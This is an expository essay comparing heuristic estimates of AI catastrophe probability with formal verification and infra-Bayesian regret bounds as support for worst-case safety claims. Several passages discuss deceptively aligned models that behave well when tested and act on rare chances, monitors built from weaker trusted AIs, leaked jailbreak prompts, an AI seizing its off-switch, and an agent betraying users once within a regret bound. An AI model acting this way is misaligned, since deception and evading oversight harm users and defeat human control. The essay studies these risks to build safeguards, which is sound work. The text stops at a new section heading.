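# Whether probability estimates without proofs can support worst-case safety claims

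## Worst-case claims and three ways to support them

A worst-case safety claim about an AI system is a claim that the system avoids catastrophe on every input, or in every environment, of some stated class. Ordinary training and testing support only weaker claims. Developers train a model to do well on average over many examples, then count its failures on further examples, and behaviour that is rare enough will not appear in either step. A mathematical proof could support a worst-case claim, but proofs about large neural networks are hard to get. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, have therefore proposed using the network's internals to estimate the probability that it acts catastrophically, without a proof and without finding an input on which it does so. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the plainest account of this proposal.

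The usefulness of such a number depends on which worst-case claim it has to support. These claims are easy to confuse when stated in words, so some notation helps.

### The model, the inputs and the detector

Write M for the model, x for an input and M(x) for the output. D is a probability distribution over inputs, for instance the prompts that a company expects its users to send. A catastrophe detector C is a program that marks an output as catastrophic (1) or not (0). The catastrophe probability is then

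$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1],$$

the chance that C marks the output of M when x comes from D. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, pose the problem in the same form, and call it low probability estimation when p is too small to show up in any affordable random sample. If a model chooses its words partly at random, the random seed can count as part of x.

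The Alignment Research Center's running example is an engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. It would be catastrophic if the assistant ever suggested building a doomsday device. "Catastrophic" here describes behaviour that must never occur, even once. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is terrible, but not catastrophic in this sense.

A good deal rests on C. The proposal assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe, and that some useful M exists which almost never sets it off. Nobody yet knows how to build such a detector. The default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI inspect each output of the stronger one, with more time to think, permission to question the stronger model and run experiments, and instructions to flag whatever it fails to understand. If C catches only one real catastrophe in a hundred, p understates the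 risk a hundredfold, and one can live with that by demanding a smaller p. It is much worse if there is some kind of catastrophe that C never catches and M knows it, because then p can be zero for a dangerous model. (Why not just run C on every output in use and block the bad ones? The proposal assumes that this costs too much, and blocking an output could itself be catastrophic where no safe fallback exists.)

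A worst-case claim can cover every input, every distribution in a class, or every environment in a class. A claim about every input means that C(M(x)) = 0 for all x in some set, and it involves no probability. A claim about every distribution means that the catastrophe probability stays below some small ε whichever distribution in the class the inputs come from. Its strength depends on the class. If the class includes, for each input, the distribution that puts all its weight on that input, the claim is equivalent to one about every input, since M either fails on a given input or doesn't. A claim about every environment covers interaction, where what M does at one step affects what it encounters at the next. Such a claim usually concerns a total over many steps, such as total reward.

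### Why reason from the worst case at all

People make worst-case assumptions for different reasons, and the reason affects whether a probability is a useful reply. The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several of these reasons.

Some worst-case claims involve an opponent. Suppose ten clever people check the plans of a misaligned AI that plans better than they do. Perhaps only a tiny share of possible plans would both do harm and get past them, but the AI is searching for exactly those plans, so their rarity doesn't make it unlikely to find one. Rebutting this worry requires arguing that nobody is searching for such plans, that they don't exist, or that they are too hard to find.

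In other cases nobody is searching for a bad option, but most of the options are bad. Training picks one network from an enormous number of possible ones. If most of the networks that score well are misaligned, training will probably produce a misaligned one, even though the training algorithm doesn't aim to. If half of them were fine, the chance of getting a fine one would be about half. Here it is fair to object that a bad outcome is far-fetched, and the right response is to argue about how common misaligned networks actually are among those that score well. The essay's author admits to having confused this case with the case of an opponent until shortly before writing.

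Cryptographers plan for the worst case by assuming an eavesdropper on every line. Most lines have none, but a scheme that survives this assumption also works in all the milder situations. Some researchers who think disaster is unlikely still concentrate on bad scenarios because they expect their work to change the odds most there. Unlikely dangers can also add up. A project with a hundred ways to fail, each with a 1% chance, has a 63% chance of failing if the failures are independent, so it can be worth removing dangers that are each unlikely.

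When the concern is how often something happens, as with the choice of a network by training, a probability is the right kind of answer. But if an opponent picks the inputs, a probability under D can be misleading, because an input that is rare under D may be the only one M ever receives. We can work out how misleading it is.

### How a probability bears on a worst-case claim

Let Q be the distribution of inputs in actual use. A difference between D and Q is a distribution shift. Suppose that no input is more than K times likelier in use than under D, so that Q(x) ≤ K·D(x) for every x. Add up over the inputs on which M fails:

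$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}[C(M(x)) = 1] = \sum_{x\ \text{bad}} Q(x) \le K \sum_{x\ \text{bad}} D(x) = Kp.$$

So the risk in use is at most K times the risk under D. If the risk under D is $10^{-12}$ and K = $10^4$, the risk per use is at most $10^{-8}$. But a popular system may answer a billion requests, and over that many uses this bound allows about ten expected catastrophes. To bring the expected number down to 0.01, the risk under D would have to be $10^{-15}$.

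The sum over uses doesn't require the uses to be independent. It holds even if users adapt their inputs to M's earlier outputs, provided that each new input, given everything before it, still obeys the K-times limit. The bound can't be improved without knowing more about Q, because an opponent who can raise the probability of any input by a factor of K can raise it on the bad inputs and reach exactly Kp (as long as Kp is at most 1).

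Learning theorists use the same condition under another name. Haghtalab, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries*, study a "smoothed" adversary, who must draw each input from a distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times that of a known base distribution, which is the K-times limit with K = 1/σ. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, observe that the set of all such distributions is a credal set, meaning a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which the learner plans for the worst member of a set, uses credal sets as its hypotheses. A catastrophe probability together with a value of K therefore supports a worst-case claim about every distribution in that set.

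The weak point is K, which is a fact about the world and can't be found by studying M's weights. If a user finds a prompt that breaks the model's safeguards and posts it online, the probability of that prompt may rise overnight from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-6}$, which makes K at least $10^{24}$. If D gives some real input no probability at all, no finite K is large enough. The Alignment Research Center suggests, as one remedy, widening D by adding noise to the training inputs or by letting other AI systems rewrite them. A wider D covers more inputs, but p then has to be correspondingly smaller to be useful. The uniform distribution over all inputs, for example, includes every catastrophic input but gives each one a tiny probability, and most of them are likely to be gibberish that nobody would ever send.

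In the extreme case, a small enough p guarantees that no bad input exists. Let D be uniform over strings of n bits. Each string has probability $2^{-n}$, so p is the number of bad strings divided by $2^n$ and can't be strictly between 0 and $2^{-n}$. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 strings, so a single bad one would make p about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$. If we know that the true p is smaller than this, we know that no bad input exists. The K-times bound gives the same result, because K = $2^{20}$ allows every distribution over the strings, including one that always produces the same string.

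The argument needs the *true* p, because an estimate can fall below the threshold even when a bad input exists. The Alignment Research Center gives an example. Suppose that a function is equally likely to have no bad input or exactly one among N, and that it is computationally hard to tell which. The sensible estimate of p is then 1/(2N). For 20-bit inputs that is about $4.8 \times 10^{-7}$, which is below the threshold, yet there is a 50% chance that a bad input exists. If the estimate is well calibrated, N times the estimate is the expected number of bad inputs, and the chance that any exist is at most that number. To be 99.9% confident that none of the million strings is bad, one would want an estimate of about $10^{-9}$.

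For language models, the probabilities needed to cover every input are impractically small. The small models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a prompt of only 30 tokens can take more than $10^{140}$ forms. For realistic systems, therefore, a probability estimate will support claims about distributions under some limit on K, but it will support claims about every single input only if the estimator can handle such small probabilities.

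### Where sampling and adversarial training give out

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw inputs from D, run the model and count the failures. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95% upper confidence limit on p after n runs without a failure. So 10,000 runs without a failure show only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Over a billion uses, that limit would allow about 300,000 catastrophes, even without distribution shift. Lowering the limit to $10^{-12}$ would take about three trillion runs without a failure. Wu and Hilton note that a sample far smaller than 1/p nearly always gives an estimate of zero, so it cannot be used to distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

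Importance sampling can estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. The tester samples from a different distribution, under which the bad event is common, and then reweights the results to correct for the difference. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this by building unsafe versions of the model under test. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of harmful output around $10^{-4}$, whereas plain sampling would need about 30,000 clean runs just to rule out a rate that high. The estimate covers only the model's random choice of words in reply to one given query, so it doesn't show which queries are dangerous. The method also works only if the unsafe version produces the harmful output.

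Developers usually address rare failures with adversarial training. A "red team" of people or programs searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and developers train the model on those inputs until the misbehaviour stops. This finds far more failures than random testing, but it has the same limit. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the red team as a random process that produces inputs, with D as the distribution of those inputs. If 10,000 independent attempts find no failures, an attempt of that sort succeeds at most 3 times in 10,000, but this bound doesn't apply to a user with a different method or more computing power. Wu and Hilton note that defences trained against one kind of search generally transfer poorly to others.

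The model may itself be the opponent. A deceptively aligned model has harmful aims but behaves well while it believes it is being tested or trained. It may look for clues about its situation, but it can evade tests without them. If it acts on one opportunity in a million, picked at random, ten thousand tests have a 1% chance of catching it, and a billion uses would cause about a thousand catastrophes.

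The case for estimating p looks stronger than one might expect, because even a deceptive model that is good at recognising tests will presumably misjudge now and then. Its probability of catastrophe under the test distribution is therefore small but higher than that of a harmless model, which would hardly ever take a catastrophic action by accident because such actions are complicated. The Alignment Research Center concludes that even a wildly inaccurate estimator could separate the two, as long as it detects that the model would act deliberately under some conditions. It only has to distinguish a one-in-a-trillion chance of deliberate catastrophe from a practically zero chance of catastrophe. The argument fails if the model is waiting for an occasion that almost never occurs under D. The Center's researchers concede that if the model is waiting for a particular input that the red team can't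 produce, neither testing nor an estimate under the red team's distribution will expose it.

### Formal verification, regret bounds and heuristic estimates

Formal verification produces a proof, usually one that a computer can check, that a system meets a written specification, such as C(M(x)) = 0 for every x in some set, in the notation above. The proof assumes that C captures what people mean by catastrophe, that the set includes the inputs that will really occur, and that the software and hardware in use match the mathematical M. It does not rely on the model's good behaviour in tests, so a deceptive model can't defeat it by behaving well only when tested. For a model with 20-bit inputs, checking that C(M(x)) = 0 on all 1,048,576 possible inputs is a proof. Larger models need proofs that exploit the network's structure, and the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic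 explanations and surprise accounting* explains why these become hard to find. A proof has to account for every way parts of the network might interact, including interactions incidental to the behaviour in question. Each interaction contributes an error term, and the proof must assume the worst about each term, so the final bound is too loose to be useful. The Center therefore regards provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long run.

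A regret bound is a theorem about an agent that learns. It limits how far the agent's total reward over T rounds can fall short of a benchmark policy's. In the infra-Bayesian version that Kosoy and Pathak study, an adversary chooses the outcome distribution each round from a set that the agent has to learn about, and the benchmark is the best worst-case reward achievable by someone who knew the sets from the start. Their bound on the shortfall grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The theorem assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true of the environment and that the reward measures what matters. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* describes the first assumption as much weaker and more realistic than the usual one, since each hypothesis may leave much unspecified. The bound does little to limit the loss in any single round. Over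 a million rounds, a shortfall of √T allows a thousand mistakes that each lose one unit of reward, which is fine for an agent that can recover from its mistakes. The K-times limit shows the same contrast. For a learner facing a smoothed adversary, the best regret bounds that Haghtalab and colleagues list grow only as the square root of ln K, whereas the catastrophe bound for a fixed model grows in proportion to K.

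A heuristic estimate is a best guess of a mathematical quantity that assumes no hidden structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. For example, most people would guess that one in ten of the decimal digits of π is 0. Nobody has proved this, and the guess rests on there being no known reason for any digit to be special. A small logic puzzle from the Alignment Research Center gives an example that can be checked by counting. Five variables are each true or false, and there are three conditions, each of which fails on one-eighth of the 32 possible settings. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability (7/8)³, or about 0.67. The true figure is 20 out of 32, or 0.625. The estimate is too high because no setting breaks two conditions at once. Once someone points this out, the three failure probabilities can be added to get three-eighths, which makes the estimate exact.

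The output is therefore a number that is open to revision, and relying on it means assuming that nobody has missed any structure that matters. This is a large assumption for a trained network, because training selects the weights so heavily that an estimate treating them as random would be terrible. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the intended remedy. Structure is tracked as training adds it to the weights, then passed as advice to a mechanistic estimator, an algorithm that works from the weights and never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The firmest result so far is for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, prove error bounds that hold on average over randomly chosen weights. Even with good advice, the way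 people search for structure may push the estimate up or down. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* lists this cherry-picking among the open problems.

No estimator of this kind can be accurate on everything, since estimating such averages accurately is at least NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known. The Alignment Research Center accepts this and pursues a weaker goal. If a model acts catastrophically whenever its input solves some huge logic puzzle, it may be infeasible to find out whether the puzzle has a solution. If the puzzle was random, the independence guess is a reasonable estimate of the risk. If training selected the puzzle because it has solutions, the information showing this passed through the training process at some point, and the Center hopes that an estimator with a comparable amount of compute could find it too.

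## A regret bound for choices with adversarial outcomes

The cleanest worst-case theorems in infra-Bayesian theory, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, are for multi-armed bandits, a standard model of repeated choice. On each round, an agent picks one of several options, observes an outcome, and collects a reward that depends on both. In the simplest classical version, each option has a fixed probability distribution over outcomes, which the agent learns about by trying the option. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) instead gives each option a credal set. After the agent chooses, an adversary picks a distribution from that option's set, and its pick may depend on everything that has happened so far.

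Kosoy uses the adversary mainly as a metaphor for parts of the world that nobody can model well. One of her examples is a controller for a city's traffic lights. Traffic on a given day depends on events around town, and drivers change their habits in response to the lights, so no fixed distribution describes the traffic.

### The guaranteed reward as a benchmark

Let H(x) be the credal set of option x, and r the reward. The expected reward that x guarantees, however the adversary behaves, is

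$$g(x) = \min_{\zeta \in H(x)} \mathbb{E}_{\zeta}[r].$$

The benchmark g* is the largest g(x) over all the options. The regret after T rounds is

$$T g^* - \min_{\text{adversary}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where the second term is what the agent earns against the adversary that treats it worst.

Suppose that options A and B each give a reward of either 1 or 0. The adversary can set the probability of a 1 anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 for A, and anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 for B. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) is the source of these numbers. A guarantees an expected reward of 0.3 and B guarantees 0.4, so g* = 0.4. An agent that always picks B has no regret, and one that always picks A can fall short by 0.1 per round. If the adversary holds A at 0.7 and B at 0.4 throughout, the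 agent that picks B expects 0.3 less per round than it would get from A, but it still has no regret, because no agent could have guaranteed more than 0.4. This benchmark is therefore weaker than the usual one in adversarial problems, which is the best single option in hindsight.

So far the agent has known the sets. Now suppose it doesn't know whether A's range starts at 0.3 or at 0.5. If it starts at 0.5, A is the better choice. The agent can try A and keep a running total, which in that case should be at most a few multiples of √n below n/2 after n rounds. Suppose the agent plays a million rounds and abandons A for good if the total ever falls more than 3.7√n below n/2. By a standard inequality, the chance of abandoning A wrongly is at most about one in a million.

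If A's range starts at 0.3, the adversary can give high rewards for a while and then lower them. But the agent leaves A before its total has dropped far below n/2, and the benchmark is only 0.4n. Its shortfall is at most about 3.7√n − 0.1n, which never exceeds 35 or so. Over a million rounds, the agent therefore gets within about 35 units of the 400,000 that an informed player could have guaranteed.

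The square root in most regret bounds comes from harder cases, where the two guarantees are closer together. If they differ by Δ instead of 0.1, the worst shortfall is about 3.5/Δ, since a smaller difference takes longer to detect. An agent that ignores the difference and always picks B loses at most Δ per round, or a million times Δ over all the rounds. The two losses are equal when Δ is about 0.0019, and each is then about 1,900, or 1.9√T.

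### The theorem and the quantities in it

Kosoy's theorem covers problems with infinitely many options. The agent cannot try each one, so the options must be related in some way. She assumes that a credal set constrains only the average outcome, through linear equations. The equations for each hypothesis depend linearly on a list of d numbers, which the agent has to learn. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and may not change faster than the outcome does.

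A small version of the traffic problem fits these assumptions. The residents of one district drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total of their trips is a fixed unknown number θ, but the split between the two destinations can vary for any reason, including how the traffic lights are set. The statement that beach trips plus cinema trips average θ is a linear equation with one unknown.

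The example with A and B doesn't fit. If the reward is all the agent sees, a linear equation can fix A's chance of paying or leave it completely open, but can't confine it to the range from 0.3 to 0.7. Kosoy says that the only motivation for requiring equations is that they make a bound much easier to derive, and that simple hypotheses in the form of inequalities often turned out to have poor bounds. (With only two options, older methods for adversarial bandits are available.)

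Under these assumptions Kosoy's algorithm has an expected regret of

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{R}{S}\, d^2\, w^{5/6} \sqrt{T} + d^2 c\right),$$

where the symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. Here w is the number of linear equations, c is the range of the reward, and R measures the size of the numbers that encode the hypotheses in suitable units. S is the sine of a kind of angle between a credal set and the boundary of the space of all distributions. It is at most 1, and the bound gets worse as it approaches zero. The number of options doesn't appear. Neither R nor S has a counterpart in the classical theory, and Kosoy's thesis contains examples showing that no bound growing as a power of T below 1 can do without either. A second version of the theorem limits the regret with probability 1 − δ instead of on average.

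The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. It finds the remaining hypothesis with the highest guarantee and plays the best option under that hypothesis until the average outcome has ruled out enough hypotheses. Then it repeats the process with those that remain. The agent that tried A first followed the same procedure on a small scale.

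Kosoy works out the quantities for another example, a doctor who adjusts a patient's doses every month. Two of the patient's three symptoms follow known formulas with unknown personal coefficients, and the third is unpredictable. Here S = 1, R is at most 12, d = 10 and w = 5, so the factor in front of √T is about 4,600 even without the hidden constants. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent can't lose more than T in T rounds, so the bound is only informative once 4,600√T drops below T. That takes about 21 million monthly rounds, or 1.8 million years. The algorithm would presumably do much better than its bound, but the bound alone gives no useful guarantee within the patient's lifetime.

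### Beyond linear hypotheses

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) drops the linear structure. A hypothesis may now give each option any closed, convex set of distributions, including ranges like those of A and B. An option may also be a whole plan for an episode of many steps.

Their theory builds on a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, which other researchers had defined for hypotheses with a single distribution per option. At each round the agent has an estimate of how outcomes depend on options. Some hypotheses would produce nearly the same observations as the estimate, to within a tolerance ε, so the coming round won't tell the agent which of them is true. It therefore needs a way of choosing that does well under all of them at once. The coefficient, dec(ε), is the worst expected shortfall per round that remains when the agent chooses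 in the best possible way. For sets, Appel and Kosoy count a hypothesis as a near match if the estimate lies almost inside its set, and they let hypotheses that are a little further off count in part. Their main theorem is

$$\text{regret} \le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}(\varepsilon) + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

Here β bounds the total error of the agent's predictions, and α bounds the total amount by which they overestimate the reward. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If dec(ε) is proportional to ε, the first term grows as √T.

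The predictions come from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis is represented by a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market price disagrees with it. One extra bettor, a pessimist, profits whenever the market predicts too much reward. Total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can keep profiting indefinitely, which limits both kinds of error. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.001, β is at most 14.5 however long the run lasts, and α is at most 5.4√T.

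The theory also gives lower bounds on regret, but they don't always match the upper bounds. For example, if dec(ε) shrinks as √ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as √T. In the linear problem, the new bound is proportional to d, while Kosoy's earlier bound was proportional to d². For episodes with a fixed number of steps and finitely many states and actions, the new bound grows as the square root of the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound grew as the number of episodes to the two-thirds power.

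These results concern how much experience an agent needs. Neither Appel and Kosoy's paper nor Kosoy's bandit paper considers computational efficiency, and it remains an open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves square-root regret in Appel and Kosoy's episodic setting. Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 paper on the tractability of robust bandits addresses computational efficiency for problems without states.

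Aryal and colleagues built what they say is the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. When each hypothesis contains a single distribution, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent, and they used this to check their code. They say their regret bounds improve on classical ones but still grow linearly with the number of rounds, so the square-root theorems don't apply to their agent.

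### When no hypothesis describes the whole world

A classical Bayesian agent starts with a list of possible environments and a probability for each. Its standard guarantees require the true environment to be on the list, a condition called realizability. No real agent can fully meet this condition, because the world contains the agent itself and much else too complex for it to simulate.

Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. A learner assumes that a coin has some fixed unknown bias, but the coin lands in runs of doubling length, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The learner never settles on a good approximation, and at the end of each long run it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't come up at all in the next run.

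David Matolcsi shows in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* that an agent can do well in every environment on a long list and still behave badly in others. Suppose the list contains only bandits, and one of the agent's two actions is always worse. The agent plays the worse action as long as its observations alternate strictly between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the better one when the pattern first breaks. In almost any bandit the pattern soon breaks, so the agent loses very little, and even in the least favourable bandit its expected loss is small. In an environment where the observations always alternate, the agent never switches to the better action.

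The infra-Bayesian theorems require only that the true environment stay within the sets that one hypothesis allows. The environment can be arbitrarily complicated within those sets, and needn't itself be a hypothesis. If several hypotheses are true in this way, the bound measures the agent against the highest of their guarantees. In Matolcsi's example, an environment produces a harmful observation at every position whose number isn't divisible by a square greater than 1 (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on). No simple machine with finitely many states generates this sequence, but it satisfies a simple partial law: the observation is harmless at every fourth and every ninth position. An adversary bound only by this law could do harm on two-thirds of the rounds, while the actual sequence is harmful on 61%. If this sequence triggered a weakness in the agent, an adversary could exploit it by producing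 the sequence and giving up the chance to do harm on the other 6% of rounds. An agent with low regret under the partial law therefore can't have such a weakness if exploiting it would do more harm than the adversary gives up.

Wider sets are easier to satisfy but guarantee less reward. A hypothesis that allows every distribution for every option is certainly true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward, so any behaviour has zero regret under it. The theorems are useful only to the extent that someone can find hypotheses that are true and narrow enough to guarantee a worthwhile reward.

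### The bound as a safety claim

Suppose a safe round earns 1, a catastrophic round earns 0, and some option is safe whatever the adversary does. Then g* = 1, and the regret equals the expected number of catastrophes. Over a million rounds, the bound of √T mentioned earlier would allow 1,000 catastrophes. A bound of 10√T, which is plausible given that α alone came to 5.4√T above, would allow 10,000, or one in every hundred rounds.

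The bound permits catastrophes at a rate of 10/√T per round, which falls as the number of rounds T grows. The rate would reach $10^{-8}$ only after $10^{18}$ rounds, and the bound would allow ten billion catastrophes over those rounds.

Penalizing catastrophes more heavily does not reduce the number that the bound allows. Suppose a catastrophe has reward −L instead of 0, for some large L. The range of rewards is now L + 1, and the regret bound scales with the range, so it becomes 10(L + 1)√T. Each catastrophe adds L + 1 to the regret, so the bound still allows 10√T of them. To exclude even one, the bound for the whole run would have to be less than L + 1, and bounds that grow with √T are far larger than that.

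The bound also doesn't limit when the losses happen. An agent that matches the benchmark for 999,999 rounds and causes a catastrophe on the last one has a regret of 1. A deceptively aligned model might behave this way. Kosoy's algorithm itself can't contain such a plan, because every step of it is written down and it has no aim besides the stated reward. But if someone defines acceptable behaviour as satisfying the regret bound, an agent that betrays its users once will count as acceptable.

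### Traps

So far, the loss from a bad round has ended with that round. A trap is an action with irreversible consequences. In the textbook case, which Matolcsi describes, there are two possible environments. In one, the first action leads to Heaven (the best possible result on every later turn) and the second leads to Hell (the worst possible result on every later turn). In the other, the outcomes are swapped. The agent can't find out which environment it is in before it chooses, and either action gives it the maximum possible regret in one of them, so no learning algorithm can have low regret in both.

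Learning theorists therefore usually exclude traps by assumption. They may require that an agent can get from any state to any other, or that the world resets after every episode. The infra-Bayesian theorems also assume there are no traps, and Matolcsi notes that neither theory explains well what an agent should do where there may be traps. Kosoy's overview of her programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), lists traps among its unsolved problems. She points out that if traps are possible, even approximating the best policy for a given prior is NP-hard, including when there are only a few deterministic hypotheses.

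Kosoy's setting can describe a trap even though a bandit has no states, but the regret bound is then trivial. Suppose that picking option A once makes every option pay nothing from then on. Each option's set of outcomes stays the same from round to round, so this environment satisfies a hypothesis only if every option's set includes "pays nothing". The guaranteed reward is then zero for every option, so an agent that picks A and earns nothing for the rest of the run has no regret.

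Aryal and colleagues tested a milder kind of trap, a very large loss after which the game continues. One option pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, each pull of the better-paying option also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The published figures fit a chance of 1% and runs of 100 rounds. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that had estimated the share of risky worlds at 1% suffered the large loss in 65% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent, which had no estimate of the share and planned for the worse case, suffered it in 4% of runs, as did a Bayesian agent with the correct estimate. The infra-Bayesian agent's rate wasn't zero because it still had to find out which option was dangerous.

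In worlds that were 99% safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of zero, compared with 1.5% for the well-informed Bayesian. But its median shortfall was 39.6, while the Bayesian's was 0.4. The two options differ by 40 over a run of 100 rounds, so the infra-Bayesian agent missed almost all of the possible gain by being cautious.

The main proposals for handling real traps involve a human. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, an agent and a human share one set of actions, such as the keys of a keyboard. At each step the agent either acts or lets the human act. Kosoy assumes that the human never enters a trap and takes the best action at least some of the time. The agent learns by watching the human, stays close to what a human might do, and delegates less over time. Under these assumptions, she proves a regret bound for environments that contain traps.

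A later scheme of hers needs less from the human, who only has to judge the danger well. Suppose the human reports a 1% chance of disaster in the next hour if left to work alone. The agent draws five samples from its model of what the human would do in that hour and carries out the one it rates best. This makes no course of action more than five times as likely, so the chance of disaster is at most 5%. This is the K-times limit from the discussion of distribution shift, with K = 5. The agent takes over only if the expected benefit outweighs the added risk. The aim is only that the human shouldn't be more likely to fail with the AI than without it. In both schemes, the protection against traps comes from an assumption about people, which the theorem extends to the agent.

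### Whether rival theories offer as much

Despite these limits, Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* for preferring a regret bound to an estimated probability of catastrophe, because a proof reduces the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions. She thinks this is much better than relying on "a sequence of heuristic steps, each of which might be erroneous" or might conceal an assumption. She also thinks experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory it is hard to know whether their results carry over to new scales and designs. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb argues that any theory of agents that act in the physical world is unrealistic if it doesn't deal with environments the agent can't fully describe. Most theories don't meet this requirement. Together these points make a case that no other approach to alignment has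 comparable guarantees, since the others either lack proofs or prove things only about agents whose hypotheses include the truth.

The case is strongest if "comparable" means a proved limit on an agent's losses in a world it can't model exactly. Even then, such theorems aren't unique to alignment research. The episodic bound that Appel and Kosoy improved came from research on games between learning agents. Other formal theories of alignment also have theorems, though of different kinds. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* treats alignment as requiring humans and AI systems to reach approximate agreement on a number of objectives. It proves that once there are enough objectives or enough agents, no amount of computing power removes the overhead of reaching agreement. This result limits what anyone can achieve, so it offers no assurance about a particular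 system. Formal verification does offer assurance about a particular system when someone can find the proof.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a different doubt, about the step from low regret to safety. In the argument he reconstructs, designers choose an objective such that any AI scoring close to the maximum would be safe, then prove a regret bound for that objective. The AI would not seize control of its own off-switch, because that would mean a bad score, which the bound rules out. Byrnes can't name a flaw in this argument, but he finds it too easy and suspects that it obscures the hard part.

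Byrnes reasons that if some type of advanced AI tends to develop goals of its own that lower its score, no general proof of low regret can exist for that type, because the claim would be false. A proof could exist only for a version with some feature that prevents the problem, and it would have to discuss that feature at length. Existing regret proofs discuss no such feature. He guesses that this is because they concern algorithms that adjust their confidence in a list of hypotheses, and these algorithms have no goals inside them that could go wrong. He expects such algorithms to stay well below human ability, and the capable ones to learn by actively pursuing ideas, as brains do.

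Kosoy disagrees about how much the theory covers. She holds that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including those based on deep neural networks, must have vanishing average regret relative to some natural prior, although nobody can yet say what the prior is or how fast the regret shrinks. If she is right, the theorems may one day apply to systems like those in use, but for now they apply only to algorithms that theorists have written down in full. They also cover only an agent's intended outputs. Kosoy has suggested guarding against an AI that acts through some other channel, such as a flaw in its operating system, by running it under a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, but this is extremely slow.

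Matolcsi, who worked through the theorems in detail, calls the general performance guarantees "pretty weak" but still an advance on the classical theory. His main worry is about agents that have unexpected good luck. For example, an infra-Bayesian agent may have learned that a hot stove burns its hand. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin, and none of its hypotheses explains why an adversary would allow so much luck. A regret bound limits losses against the worst adversary that a hypothesis permits. The agent's luck has already earned it more than any benchmark requires, so it can touch the stove without breaking the bound.

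In reply, Kosoy granted that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove. She argued that a natural algorithm would touch it only if doing so made sense under some plausible hypothesis, and that exploration sometimes requires it. She tried to state a stricter condition that would forbid touching the stove, but withdrew her first attempt because two true hypotheses could require incompatible policies. She tentatively concluded that a learner with a rich enough set of hypotheses may sometimes have to touch the stove.

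In 2026, Kosoy addressed how anyone would become confident in the assumptions. A critic had expressed the hope that she and Appel wouldn't unilaterally build a superintelligent AI on one of their alignment proposals, whose assumptions very few people understand well enough to question. Kosoy replied that she does hope to build one eventually, but only once the theory is much more developed and the assumptions have passed extensive checks. Researchers would reduce the assumptions to a simple core, study what follows from them, and connect them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. They would also build scaled-down models and examine them with interpretability tools derived from the theory. Even then, she would go ahead only if waiting for still stronger validation had become infeasible because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and wouldn't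 agree to pause.

These checks provide the kind of evidence that scientists gather for any theory, not proof, and people can disagree about how much confidence it warrants. Kosoy's approach does have the advantage of explicit assumptions, which critics can challenge one at a time. But if the checks leave a 1% chance that an assumption is false in a way that matters, the safety claim is subject to that 1% chance however tight the regret bound is, and someone has to estimate it without a theorem.

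## A transformer that picks the largest number: proof and estimate compared

Regret bounds cover fully specified learning algorithms. Formal verification can instead start from a trained network's weights, regardless of how the network was trained. Researchers have produced both proofs of this kind and a heuristic estimate for one small family of networks, so we can compare the two directly.

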